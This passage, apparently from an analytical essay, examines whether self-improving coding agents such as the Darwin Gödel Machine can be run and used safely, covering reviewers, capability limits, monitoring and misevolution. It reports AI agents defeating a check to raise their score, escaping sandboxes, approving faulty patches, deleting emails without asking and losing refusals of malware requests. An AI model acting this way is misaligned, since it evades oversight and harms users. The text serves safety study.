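A reviewer can also notice a fault and approve the change anyway. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) gave Claude 5.5 models plausible but wrong patches to review. At high effort, the Haiku model accepted 28 wrong patches, and in 16 of those reviews it had named the defect. It may have decided that the task did not require the behaviour in question, though the researchers did not establish why. An outer loop that used only the verdict would have discarded those 16 warnings. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) describes the opposite error, in which a reviewer rightly blocks a change but gives the wrong reason. A programmer who trusted that reason could fix the wrong thing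 and leave the weakness in place.

These three studies test models, so they do not provide a value of c for the people who reviewed the DGM. That value may also fall as people rely more on AI. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned a new programming library. Those who used AI were worse at reading code and finding bugs, skills a reviewer needs.

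### Supervising agents like employees

The journalist Timothy B. Lee is more optimistic. In *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* (Understanding AI, 2025), he argues that organisations already know how to delegate work to people whose goals may differ from their own, and that most of their methods also apply to agents.

In Lee's argument, people review an agent's finished work rather than approve each step. When he tried Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, it kept asking permission to run commands that he often did not understand. He grew tired of the requests and gave it blanket permission for many common commands. He now prefers to give each agent a sandbox with only the files it needs, let it finish, and inspect the result. If the result is bad, the user deletes that copy of the agent and tries again. If it is good, it still has to pass the checks that careful companies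 apply to human programmers' work: automated tests, review by an experienced developer, and a gradual release that they can reverse.

Reviewing only the final agent suits a DGM run quite well. Nobody needs to approve thousands of commands in a sandbox if a person will read the final agent before anyone uses it. The comparison with a manager reviewing an employee's work fails at one point, because a rejected draft has no further influence, while the DGM archive lets a flawed variant shape later ones before anybody has read it.

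Lee also expects programmers to have more time for review once agents take over routine coding. This did not happen at the company He and colleagues studied, at least not in the form of more reviews with written comments. The company's target may be part of the reason, because it counted merged changes and gave no credit for careful reading. Lee accepts that some organisations will supervise their agents badly, so this one case does not refute him, but it does show that the extra time for review doesn't appear automatically.

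*Hyperagents* warns that agents may change faster than people can audit them. Lee's advice to inspect results instead of steps could also address this concern, but only if people can still read the results. So far they can, since the DGM's best agents consist of ordinary programming changes. An agent that had rewritten itself for thousands of rounds could be too complicated to review on exit, and by then it would be impossible to read each step.

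Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, would avoid that situation by keeping people involved throughout the research. Foerster also worked on *Hyperagents*. In their approach, which they call co-improvement, people and AI choose problems, design experiments and analyse errors together, and both get better at research. They expect this to be faster and safer than full automation, because today's AI cannot yet do the whole job and people can correct its direction along the way. Their position paper includes no experiment comparing the two approaches.

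A DGM run could adopt part of co-improvement with little effort. A person could write the six or so daily feature requests that o1 wrote, and would then know what each change was supposed to do. She would still have to read the code, because an agent may not follow its instructions, as when variant 114 removed the markers. If co-improvement succeeds, Weston and Foerster expect it to end in a system that can improve itself, and people would then have to decide again how much to leave to that system.

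People can also approve each step without staying in control. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, warns that they may lose track of what is going on and continue because the AI argues that the next step is safe. He compares them to a judge deciding on bail after a computer has labelled the defendant high-risk. He reasons that if experienced judges tend to defer to a simple program in a familiar setting, people will find it even harder to overrule a superhuman AI's opinion of its successor.

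Bodkin and colleagues propose testing for this directly through comprehension audits, in which an independent expert picks a piece of work and, at short notice, asks the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If they can't, they have to pause every release that depends on that work until they can. The experts would audit a sample because they could not examine everything. If a quarter of all contributions would fail, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If one in twenty would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits.

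Sampling of this kind can detect a general loss of understanding, but it is bad at finding one dangerous edit. If one of the DGM's 80 variants contained a hidden fault, a random sample of 17 would include it only 21% of the time. The audits are aimed at large AI laboratories and still need to be tried in one. They also do not require anyone to explain why a model behaves as it does, which is often the hardest part of explaining a change to an agent's scaffold.

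### Letting AI models do the reviewing

The obvious way to keep up with an agent's output is to have other AI models read it. They could read all 2,850 logs of a DGM run without tiring, and they sometimes check things that people don't. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), expert scientists assessed AI-written reviews of published papers. Several were impressed that the AI had opened the papers' code and found errors in it. One said a human reviewer would not have done this, even though the error, if real, undermined the paper's main data. AI review can also find security flaws in working software. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* describes a tool that proposes a specific weakness, then checks each assumption behind it against the project's code. The tool led to the discovery of twelve previously undisclosed vulnerabilities in five projects, each with a working demonstration.

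The gain from a second reviewer depends on whether it misses the same faults as the first. If each of two reviewers misses a share m of the faults, and their misses have a correlation ρ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical), then the share that both miss is

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

Two reviewers who each miss 20% of faults would together miss 4% if their misses were independent, and 20% if they missed the same faults. At a correlation of 0.5, they would together miss 12%, so the second reviewer would catch only 40% of the faults the first one missed.

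A reviewer that runs on the same model as the agent that wrote the change is likely to miss many of the same mistakes. The agent can correct any mistake it recognises while writing, so those that reach the reviewer are disproportionately ones the model did not recognise. Planted bugs do not test for this, because the agent did not write them. A model asked to look for faults may still notice some that it overlooked when writing code. But in a self-improving loop, any mistake that both the agent and the reviewer miss enters the archive and is passed on to later variants.

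A reviewer from another company's model family should help, because the wide range of results in *The Specification as Quality Gate* suggests that families differ in what they detect. But developers train their models on much of the same public text, so all families may share some blind spots. No model can make up for missing information, such as the purpose of the DGM's log markers. Researchers also have to keep the reviewer's code out of the agent's reach, which was not done for the overseer in the Self-Improving Coding Agent.

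People who check an AI reviewer's findings can add an independent view only if they do the checking themselves. One of the experts in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* reported using Claude Code to verify the AI reviewers' claims. Another agreed with a criticism without reading all the code. Bodkin and colleagues accept AI review as one layer of control, but not as a replacement for human understanding without proof that it is adequate. Conitzer has a related objection to handing safety research over to AI entirely. The last piece of that research people did would be building the system that takes over, and the system itself would be left to find any mistakes they made.

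Researchers could measure how well their own review process works by planting known faults among the changes and counting how many the reviewers stop. Bodkin and colleagues describe a similar proposal by Chan and colleagues, in which an organisation directs an AI system to sabotage experiments and checks whether its oversight catches the attempt. A small trial would not justify much confidence. Even if the reviewers caught all 20 planted faults, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. The planted faults would also have to resemble the ones the agents produce, including edits that look like tidying up.

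## The limited ability of the underlying models

Reviewers miss faults, records reveal them late, and sandboxes can have gaps. The fifth premise of the DGM's safety case is that today's foundation models are too weak to do much harm even if something gets past these safeguards. Zhang and colleagues mention this premise before they mention the sandbox when they explain why their work is safe.

"Darwin Gödel Machine: Open-Ended Evolution of Self-Improving Agents" does not list the limitations it refers to. Its conclusion comes closest, stating that foundation models cannot yet match the experts who build the best commercial agents, for instance in reasoning. The DGM therefore needs a lot of computation to find improvements. This kind of weakness slows self-improvement, but it doesn't show that a model could not find a security hole in its container or write a harmful edit that looks harmless.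 The safety case has to rule out both abilities.

### What evidence of inability looks like

AI companies have relied mainly on inability arguments to claim that their systems could not cause a catastrophe, according to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024). The usual evidence is a capability evaluation, a set of tasks that measures whether a model can do a particular thing and how well. The results help to estimate

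P(the AI causes an unacceptable outcome | the AI is scheming)

where a scheming AI is one that pursues aims of its own and hides them from the people who run it. The estimate takes bad intentions for granted and asks what would follow. If the answer is "very little", nobody needs to find out what the model intends.

In practice, a developer has to break down the claim that a system "could not cause serious harm." *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a case that divides this claim into capability red lines, which are specific abilities the system must not have, and gives evidence that the system falls short of each. The paper offers this as an illustration and doesn't claim that such a case would be sound.

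Clymer and colleagues attach three conditions to claims that a model lacks an ability. Extra training on the stand-in tasks must reliably bring out the model's ability, or the model's failure proves little. The red team must be about as good as the users and the AI systems at finding harmful strategies. The inability must also last while the systems learn or people modify them.

A self-improving agent makes the last condition especially hard to meet. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) writes an agent as a pair:

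A = (θ, Σ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights and Σ for the scaffold. A DGM run holds θ fixed and produces a new Σ with every variant. A test of the starting agent covers only one pair of θ and Σ, but the safety case has to cover every pair the search might reach. Nobody can test scaffolds that don't exist yet, so the safety margin has to be wide enough to allow for them.

Zhang and colleagues' results suggest how wide that margin should be. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about three times as many SWE-bench tasks in the evolved scaffold as in the simple one, so an evaluator who used only the simple scaffold would have badly underestimated the model. Reading the evolved code would not have corrected the mistake. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* points out that inspecting a scaffold does not establish how well it will perform.

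A small team could run a modest version of such a test. The researchers could build a container with deliberate flaws and ask the model to contact a blocked address, read a file outside its workspace, or get a planted fault past a reviewer. They would use their best scaffolds, including evolved ones. If these tasks cost as much to run as SWE-bench tasks did, sixty of them would add about $350 to a $22,000 experiment. A failure would be weaker evidence that the model lacked the ability if it could recognise that it was being tested, since it might then fail on purpose.

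### A new model in an old archive

Evidence that a model can't do something applies only to the model tested, so it no longer holds once someone replaces that model. For an agent that edits its own scaffold, replacing the model can be as simple as changing a name in the settings, while the archive, the sandbox and the evolved code stay the same.

Zhang and colleagues made several such swaps, with no further self-modification:

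| Model running the agent | Benchmark | Starting scaffold | Evolved scaffold | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | SWE-bench | 19.0% | 59.5% | 40.5 |
| o3-mini | SWE-bench | 23.0% | 33.0% | 10.0 |
| o3-mini (used for tests in the search) | Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% | 16.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Polyglot | 32.0% | 33.3% | 1.3 |
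| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Polyglot | 35.6% | 36.8% | 1.2 |

On SWE-bench, the newer Claude model did no better than the older one in the starting scaffold, and its advantage appeared only in the evolved code. On Polyglot, by contrast, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 35.6% in the unmodified starting scaffold, higher than o3-mini had scored after 80 rounds of evolution. Swapping models can also lower the score, as it did when o3-mini was put into the agent that had evolved on SWE-bench. Neither the model's record nor the scaffold's would have predicted all six rows, so people have to test a new combination to know what it can do.

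*Mendel Gödel Machine* proposes evolving scaffolds on cheap models and reusing them on stronger ones. Its researchers evolved a scaffold with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small model, then froze the scaffold and changed only the model. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 45.0% in the original scaffold and 75.0% in the evolved one, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash went from 50.0% to 66.7%. A scaffold evolved on Polyglot reached 96.9% on the full benchmark with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

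This saves money, but the safety evidence then comes from a different system than the one people end up using. If nothing went wrong during the search, that is evidence about the agent running on Qwen. When somebody later runs the agent on DeepSeek, it has the same lineage but different abilities.

The other safeguards in the DGM's case do little to catch such a change. The archive records edits to the scaffold, but a model swap may not involve any. A reviewer who reads code changes would see at most a new model name. A cap on rounds doesn't apply, because the swap takes none. The sandbox works as before, but it now has to contain a more capable program.

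The upgrade from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet was small, and running the published code with a model from late 2026 is a much bigger one.

### How far the models have moved

METR, the research organisation that helped analyse the Hugging Face attack, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. Task length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the model spends, so it indicates how hard a task is. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. The 80% horizon, which is shorter, is the same measure for an 80% success rate.

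*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon measure, put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at about 50 minutes and that of OpenAI's o3 at around 110. The DGM's main model was older than both. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a new set of tasks, most of the new estimates fell within the uncertainty ranges of the earlier ones.

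By the spring of 2026, those tasks were too easy to measure the best models. METR warned on its tracking page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

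Forty hours is 48 times as long as 50 minutes. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, and the newer one is second-hand, so the ratio is rough. Even so, it gives an idea of how quickly a safety margin can disappear. Suppose a dangerous task would take an expert H hours, a model's horizon is h hours, and the horizon doubles every D months. The margin then lasts for

D × log₂(H / h) months

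With a doubling time (D) of 3.6 months, a tenfold margin is gone in 12 months and a fourfold margin in about seven. With the seven-month doubling time that METR's researchers found for the years since 2019, the tenfold margin would last almost two years.

The formula is optimistic in using a model that succeeds half the time as its end point. A self-improving loop makes many attempts, so a model that succeeds once in twenty tries may already be a problem. The formula's accuracy also depends on how closely METR's software tasks resemble the dangerous one, so a team that wanted to use it would have to measure a time horizon on tasks similar to an escape.

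New models also arrive faster than most research projects finish. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on one test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Researchers have good reason to switch to the newer model, but each such switch requires new evidence that the underlying model's ability is limited.

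### Weak judgment and strong engineering

There is good evidence that time horizons overstate models' ability in ordinary work. METR's November tests included tasks that call for judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the likely reason. Developers improve models by rewarding correct answers. This works well in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but less well where success is vague or slow to confirm.

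OpenAI's figures on its own research show a similar gap. Its agents now complete 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to the Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring a training run to 25% for writing code to run and serve models. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have given the agents different tasks as the models improved, so the trend may not reflect ability alone.

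On those numbers, agents fail at most tasks that take a few hours, although METR's chart puts the best models' time horizon at a week. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI can do in messy real work, and that the gap is growing. The comparison isn't exact, because METR and OpenAI's staff each choose their own tasks. But Naam is right that automatically scored benchmarks favour the tasks that models are best at.

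People still supply most of the research ideas. OpenAI's specialists attributed the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra mainly to humans, though some who worked on the early stage of training said they had developed solutions with an agent. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore et al., 2026) found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its successors.

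It is less clear how much AI speeds up research overall. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version, in which the company's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was probably too high, but admitted that the true figure might exceed two.

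METR then examined the company's data for 11 weeks and concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times and METR's tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. The twofold estimate depends on the method, falling to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

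This assessment supersedes Anthropic's August statement, but it doesn't show that models can do research alone. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mostly use AI as an assistant. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who summarises METR's view that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

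The episode also shows how easily a developer can pass a limit without knowing for sure that it has. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. But in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had a written threshold, internal data and staff to study them, while the DGM's safety discussion doesn't set a threshold at all.

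### Which weaknesses protect a small experiment

Poor research judgment would be reassuring if the DGM's safety depended on it. Most of the ways in which a contained run could go wrong require something else:

| What goes wrong | Ability it requires | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gets out of its sandbox | Finding and using flaws in software or settings | OpenAI's agents did this in July 2026 |
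| The agent raises its score by defeating a check | Working out what the check depends on | A DGM variant running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this in two edits |
| A harmful edit gets past a reviewer | Writing code that looks routine | The same edit looked like tidying up |
| The agent designs a far better successor unaided | Choosing promising research directions | Models still do badly at judgment tasks |

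Most of the evidence of weakness is in the last row, which matters least for a DGM run. The agent in such a run needs little judgment, because the researchers have chosen the goal, a separate model proposes the changes, and test results determine which changes are kept. In effect, the outer loop turns self-improvement into a series of automatically scored programming tasks, the kind of work on which models have improved fastest.

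Escaping a sandbox is the same kind of task, because an agent finds out at once whether it has opened a blocked connection. If it hasn't, it can try something different, much as it would when fixing a bug. A model could fail every one of METR's judgment tasks and still be good at this. There is no contradiction between OpenAI's agents breaking into another company's systems and METR's staff rejecting every AI-designed evaluation in the same year.

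Weak judgment probably still limits the damage an escaped agent can do. An agent that cannot plan a long, open-ended project is less likely to keep itself running or to pursue a large aim for weeks, though it could still harm the first computer it reaches.

The premise is still believable for the models in the original runs, although the researchers had no measurements to support it. Applying it to a model from late 2026 requires testing the specific abilities in the table's first three rows, and a low score on research tasks is not a substitute for those tests.

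### Self-improving agents on 2026 models

Researchers have already built self-improving agents on models much newer than the DGM's. *Mendel Gödel Machine* ran its search in containers without network access, using a small 2026 model and eight NVIDIA H100 chips.

*Ouroboros* pairs its agent with some of the strongest models available and gives it far more contact with the world. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the agent scored 87.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of difficult command-line tasks. Self-modification was off in these tests but on in a separate 161-day live experiment, in which an agent called Hope talked to about 3,600 people by web chat, voice, email and social media. Hope decided for itself which suggestions to act on and made 1,085 recorded changes to its own code, between six and seven a day. The researchers do not specify which models Hope ran on, so the experiment can't show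 how a particular frontier model behaves when it rewrites itself.

A sandbox like the DGM's would have made Hope's conversations impossible, so the researchers relied on other controls. A panel of AI models reviews each change before it takes effect, and the system checks that nobody has altered the change during the review. The panel recently blocked 63.5% of attempts. The agent cannot reach the spending limit, and messages from the public cannot trigger commands or code changes. An operator can also stop every process with a command that the agent never handles.

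The researchers report that Hope never resisted a shutdown, but they also report several accidents that required no unusual ability. In older benchmark runs, the agent had inherited access to its operator's home directory, so repeated attempts at a task could leave files on the operator's real desktop. In another set of tests, agents working in parallel could act on the wrong virtual machine after a reset. During self-directed work, almost all of the agent's unsaved code was deleted, which triggered a recovery mechanism.

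The safety section of *Ouroboros* assumes that evolution may give the agent stronger tools and more autonomy. It never argues that the model is too weak to do harm, and relies entirely on limits that must hold however capable the agent becomes. This is a more honest starting point for a 2026 model than the DGM's fifth premise, but it depends heavily on the reviewers, which are also AI models. *Ouroboros* acknowledges that they may share the agent's blind spots.

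## Whether a contained run yields an agent that is safe to use

A run can finish without incident and still produce an agent that is unsafe to use. Once a developer installs the winning variant on her own computer, the researchers' sandbox no longer contains it, so her safety depends mostly on how the agent behaves.

### What the score leaves out

Suppose an early variant asks its user for confirmation before it deletes a file. A coding benchmark gives no points for this. If a later edit removes the question, the score stays the same and the DGM's selection rule treats both versions alike. The edit may even raise the score, because an agent that never stops to ask has more time for the task. The version that doesn't ask would then probably have more descendants, even though the sandbox had contained every variant throughout the run.

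Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman described the general problem in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020), years before the DGM, on which Clune was a senior researcher. They discuss open-ended search, which keeps producing new and varied solutions instead of working toward one specified result. They distinguish what the experimenter wants, including that nobody gets hurt, from what the search rewards and from what the resulting agents pursue. For example, biological evolution rewarded survival and reproduction, but it produced people who crave food and now overeat where it is plentiful.

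Designers of an ordinary search try to reward the result they want, while designers of an open-ended search reward conditions they guess will lead to good results. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that this makes the results of open-ended search harder to control, and that tighter control may reduce the creativity that makes the search useful. They compare two societies trying to develop a technology. In one, a central agency decides what scientists may study and share, and progress suffers. In the other, scientists publish everything, including better ways to make weapons. The paper offers few confident recommendations for getting the benefits of both.

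The DGM is an easier case than the systems they had in mind, because its benchmark measures coding ability fairly directly. But the DGM controls safe behaviour only very indirectly, because the loop rewards coding and the researchers have to hope that it preserves everything else.

### Same weights, fewer refusals

A defender can answer that companies train the model itself to refuse harmful requests, and that this training should survive any number of scaffold edits because the DGM doesn't change the model's weights. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) report experiments that suggest it may not. They define misevolution as self-improvement that goes wrong in unintended ways and leads to undesirable or harmful results, even without an attacker. They divide an agent into four parts that can change (model, memory, tools and workflow) and tested each separately.

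The workflow experiment is the closest to the DGM. It used AFlow, which writes workflows as code and searches for better ones, with a fixed model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Over 20 rounds, accuracy on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, rose from 81.6% to 93.3%. Shao and colleagues then tested the first and the best workflow on RedCode-Gen, a set of 160 requests for malicious software. From the first workflow to the best, the refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6% and the share of successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

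The new workflow looked harmless. It had the model write three answers independently and then choose one. When choosing, the model could favour the more detailed answer, which for a malware request may also be the more harmful one. In one case, it chose a version that communicated with an attacker's server over one that only printed messages.

Simple arithmetic may explain much of the drop. If the three answers were independent and the last step always preferred an answer to a refusal, the workflow would refuse only when all three answers were refusals:

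0.363³ ≈ 0.048

That is close to the measured 5.6%. This is only a rough illustration, because a model refuses some requests more readily than others and its answers are therefore unlikely to be fully independent. But it shows how an ordinary improvement can weaken a safeguard without changing the model. The DGM's best SWE-bench agent also makes several attempts and has a model pick the best. Shao and colleagues did not test the DGM or any similar agent that rewrites its own code, so the size of the effect in such agents is unknown.

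The memory experiments also did not change the model's weights. SE-Agent, a coding agent, worked on 50 SWE-bench problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies from its attempts. Its success rate rose from 46% to 60%, but with these strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4% of the malware requests, down from 99.4%. Part of this drop may come from filling the prompt with text about completing coding tasks, regardless of what the text recommends.

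Memory can also teach an agent a bad shortcut. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 scenarios in which an agent saw records of past cases with their ratings, then received a new request. One customer-service agent, whose records linked refunds with high ratings, issued a refund to a customer who had only asked about the exchange policy. In one of three runs, a judge model rated Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses unsafe in 39 of the 40 scenarios and GPT-5's in 14. Without the records, none of the models gave an unsafe response. The researchers designed the records to create a conflict, so these results show how easily memory can mislead a model, not how often it does in practice.

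In a 100-round simulation of customer service, the agent's behaviour was stable until it granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating for it. By round 60, its safety had collapsed. A test at round 50 would have given no warning of this. Hyperagents could be vulnerable to the same problem, because some of them keep notes that later generations consult.

### Reused tools and retrained models

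An agent can also create a danger by saving a tool for later. In 25 test cases, Shao and colleagues gave agents a harmless task for which they might write a tool, such as unpacking an archive into a folder. The agents then received a similar task with a hidden risk, such as an archive built to write files outside that folder. Across eight models, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely, sometimes because the tool was faulty and sometimes because the agent used a sound tool carelessly. The experiment shows that agents kept and reused unsafe code, but it doesn't show that they became less safe, because it has no earlier safety rate for comparison.

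Agents were even worse at judging other people's tools. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, which gave 371 samples, and asked agents to turn each one into a tool. The most cautious of six models refused only 7.28% of the samples.

The main test of changes to the model itself used Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model invents coding problems and trains on its attempts to solve them. All four retrained models scored lower on every safety benchmark used. One 7-billion-parameter coding model's refusal rate for malware requests fell from 31.3% to 0.6%, while its score on a mathematics benchmark rose from 54.0% to 72.6%. Shao and colleagues found nothing harmful in the problems this model had set itself. They suspect that the pressure to improve on tasks caused the decline in safety, because safety training can be shallow and further training can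 easily overwrite it.

SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer from its own failures, also became less safe overall. It completed 55.3% of unsafe tasks after training, up from 39.5%. The rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4% on phishing websites but fell from 44.4% to 12.5% on tasks with captchas, the puzzles websites use to block bots. The test had only 140 cases in ten categories, so the figures for single categories are rough.

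Shao and colleagues tried a simple remedy for each kind of change. They trained the Absolute-Zero model on 1,000 examples of safe answers, told SE-Agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself, and told AFlow's selection step to avoid harmful answers.

| What changed | Task score, before and after | Original safety rate | After self-improvement | After the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
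| Weights (Absolute-Zero, 7B base model) | 64.8% to 74.4% on mathematics | 64.0% safe responses | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory (SE-Agent) | 46.0% to 60.0% on SWE-bench tasks | 99.4% of malware requests refused | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow (AFlow) | 81.6% to 93.3% on HumanEval | 36.3% of malware requests refused | 5.6% | 13.1% |

None of the remedies restored the original refusal rate. The instructions for memory and workflow each recovered only about a quarter of the lost refusals, although SE-Agent solved as many coding problems with its instruction as without it. The workflow remedy also required people to have already found the step that caused the problem. A warning worked better for outside tools, raising the best model's refusal rate from 7.28% to 69.0%, but the agent still accepted nearly a third of the malicious projects. Shao and colleagues also recommend scanning new tools for flaws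 and checking them again before each reuse, but they did not test these measures.

### Monitoring for drift

Another approach is to watch for such losses while the system is improving. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, compare each new response with the system's first response to the same task. They combine four kinds of change, each on a scale from 0 to 1, into a Goal Drift Index:

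index = 0.38 × meaning + 0.29 × distribution + 0.21 × structure + 0.12 × vocabulary

The researchers measure change in meaning by turning each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The distribution term compares a set of recent responses with the original ones. The structure term covers features such as length and lists, and the vocabulary term covers the words used. The researchers chose the weights to match people's judgments of which responses had drifted. The system stops if the index passes 0.44. It also checks explicit constraints, such as whether code is valid Python, and estimates the risk that quality will fall back.

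Sahoo and colleagues had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, revise its answers to 189 tasks for up to 20 cycles. Average quality rose from 0.672 to 0.795 on coding and from 0.689 to 0.805 on mathematics, with no broken constraints. On questions that test truthfulness, quality rose only from 0.678 to 0.704, and the answers broke constraints 170 times. In 91 of these cases, the model made something up. The average drift index stayed between 0.32 and 0.36 in all three areas.

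These results don't show that the monitoring kept the model safe, because there was no comparison run without it. Sahoo and colleagues say only that such a run would probably have drifted more. The model revised its answers through prompts and did not rewrite a scaffold, so the test is weak evidence about an agent like the DGM's. The paper's basic figures are also inconsistent. It gives the share of tasks that converged as both 27.5% and 91.5%, and the number of calibration tasks as both six and 18.

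More basically, the index measures how much an agent has changed, not whether the change is harmful. It can record a large drift when a badly wrong answer is corrected, and may record almost none when the one line that asks for permission is deleted. The tasks were also ordinary coding, mathematics and factual questions, so they would not reveal a loss of refusals like the one in SE-Agent. Sahoo and colleagues describe the framework as "necessary but insufficient" and acknowledge that it cannot reveal faults already present in the starting model.

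### Published code and undeployed agents

The defender's best answer is that Zhang and colleagues did not deploy the DGM's agents, planned a release with the sandbox on by default, and warned against running such agents without one. A lost safeguard in an agent that nobody uses does no harm, so misevolution doesn't refute the claim that the experiments were safe to run.

Zhang and colleagues have made all their code public, so anyone can ignore a warning and switch off the sandbox in their own copy. Default settings still matter, because many people never change them. Shao and colleagues plan to go a little further with a licence that would forbid harmful uses of their code. They also reserve the right to withdraw the release after severe misuse, but they could not withdraw copies that people had already downloaded.

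Publication also has clear benefits. The audit for harness tampering and the October 2026 study of archives both relied on published material from the DGM. Keeping the code secret would do little to stop others from building similar agents, since the basic loop is easy to describe and several teams have built their own versions. Publishing safety results for the starting and evolved agents side by side would be a more useful precaution, because users could see what had changed, which they could not learn from a general warning.

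### Agents that change themselves at work

The defence that nobody deployed the agents assumes that self-improvement happens before use. *Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that improves itself during use. It starts with about 100 lines of code and only the ability to run commands. While it works on a software problem, it can write new tools for itself as scripts. After every step, a message prompts the agent to consider whether a new or better tool would help. In one task, it wrote a program to read files in MARC, a format for library records, because the bug involved them.

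The method adds little to the underlying agent, mainly instructions in the prompt and the repeated message. With Gemini 3 Pro as its model, the agent solved 77.4% of SWE-bench Verified with these additions and 74.2% without them. On a 60-task subset, the agent with the additions scored 65.0% and the DGM's agent scored 53.3%. The method needed no search beforehand, whereas Xia and colleagues put the DGM's search at 1,231 hours.

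Live-SWE-agent changes less of itself than the DGM. In practice it only adds tools, and its main loop stays fixed. The published tests are benchmarks with a limit of 250 steps and $3 per problem. But Xia and colleagues designed it to evolve while solving real problems, so making the experiment safe cannot be separated from making the agent safe to use. An archive, a score for each variant and a review before release would come too late for a tool that the agent writes and runs in the middle of a job.

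*Position* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026) relays reports of agents that already change themselves in use. One instance of OpenClaw, an agent with hundreds of thousands of users, reportedly scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to the file that guides its behaviour. Its user noticed the resulting change two weeks later. Another instance began deleting a user's emails after it condensed its working memory and lost the instruction to ask first. These accounts are second-hand, but neither incident required an attack or unusual ability.

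Sheth and colleagues conclude that safety work must come before the deployment of open-ended agents, because a safety test of such a system goes out of date. They define an open-ended system as one that keeps producing things that are new to an observer but that the observer can learn to predict. If R(t, A) is the harm that observers at time t expect from a product A, then a test can establish that

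R(t, A) ≤ ε

for some acceptable limit ε. The system may later produce something above that limit, which the test did not cover. If observers stop learning at time t, some later products will always be harder for them to predict than earlier ones. A test therefore has to be repeated for as long as the system keeps changing.

The argument depends on the system being open-ended in this sense, and nobody has shown that the DGM is. Progress in *Hyperagents* levelled off within a few hundred rounds. But the practical advice still holds for less ambitious systems, because the customer-service agent in Shao and colleagues' simulation changed after only one misleading rating.

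Sheth and colleagues don't make clear how much development they want to restrict. They first say that researchers must address the risks before further development, but in reply to critics they say they don't want to restrict development broadly. The second position is compatible with running the DGM in a laboratory. They also claim that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety must make the third worse. That seems too strong, because a faster safety test could allow more of all three.

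### Making safety part of the score

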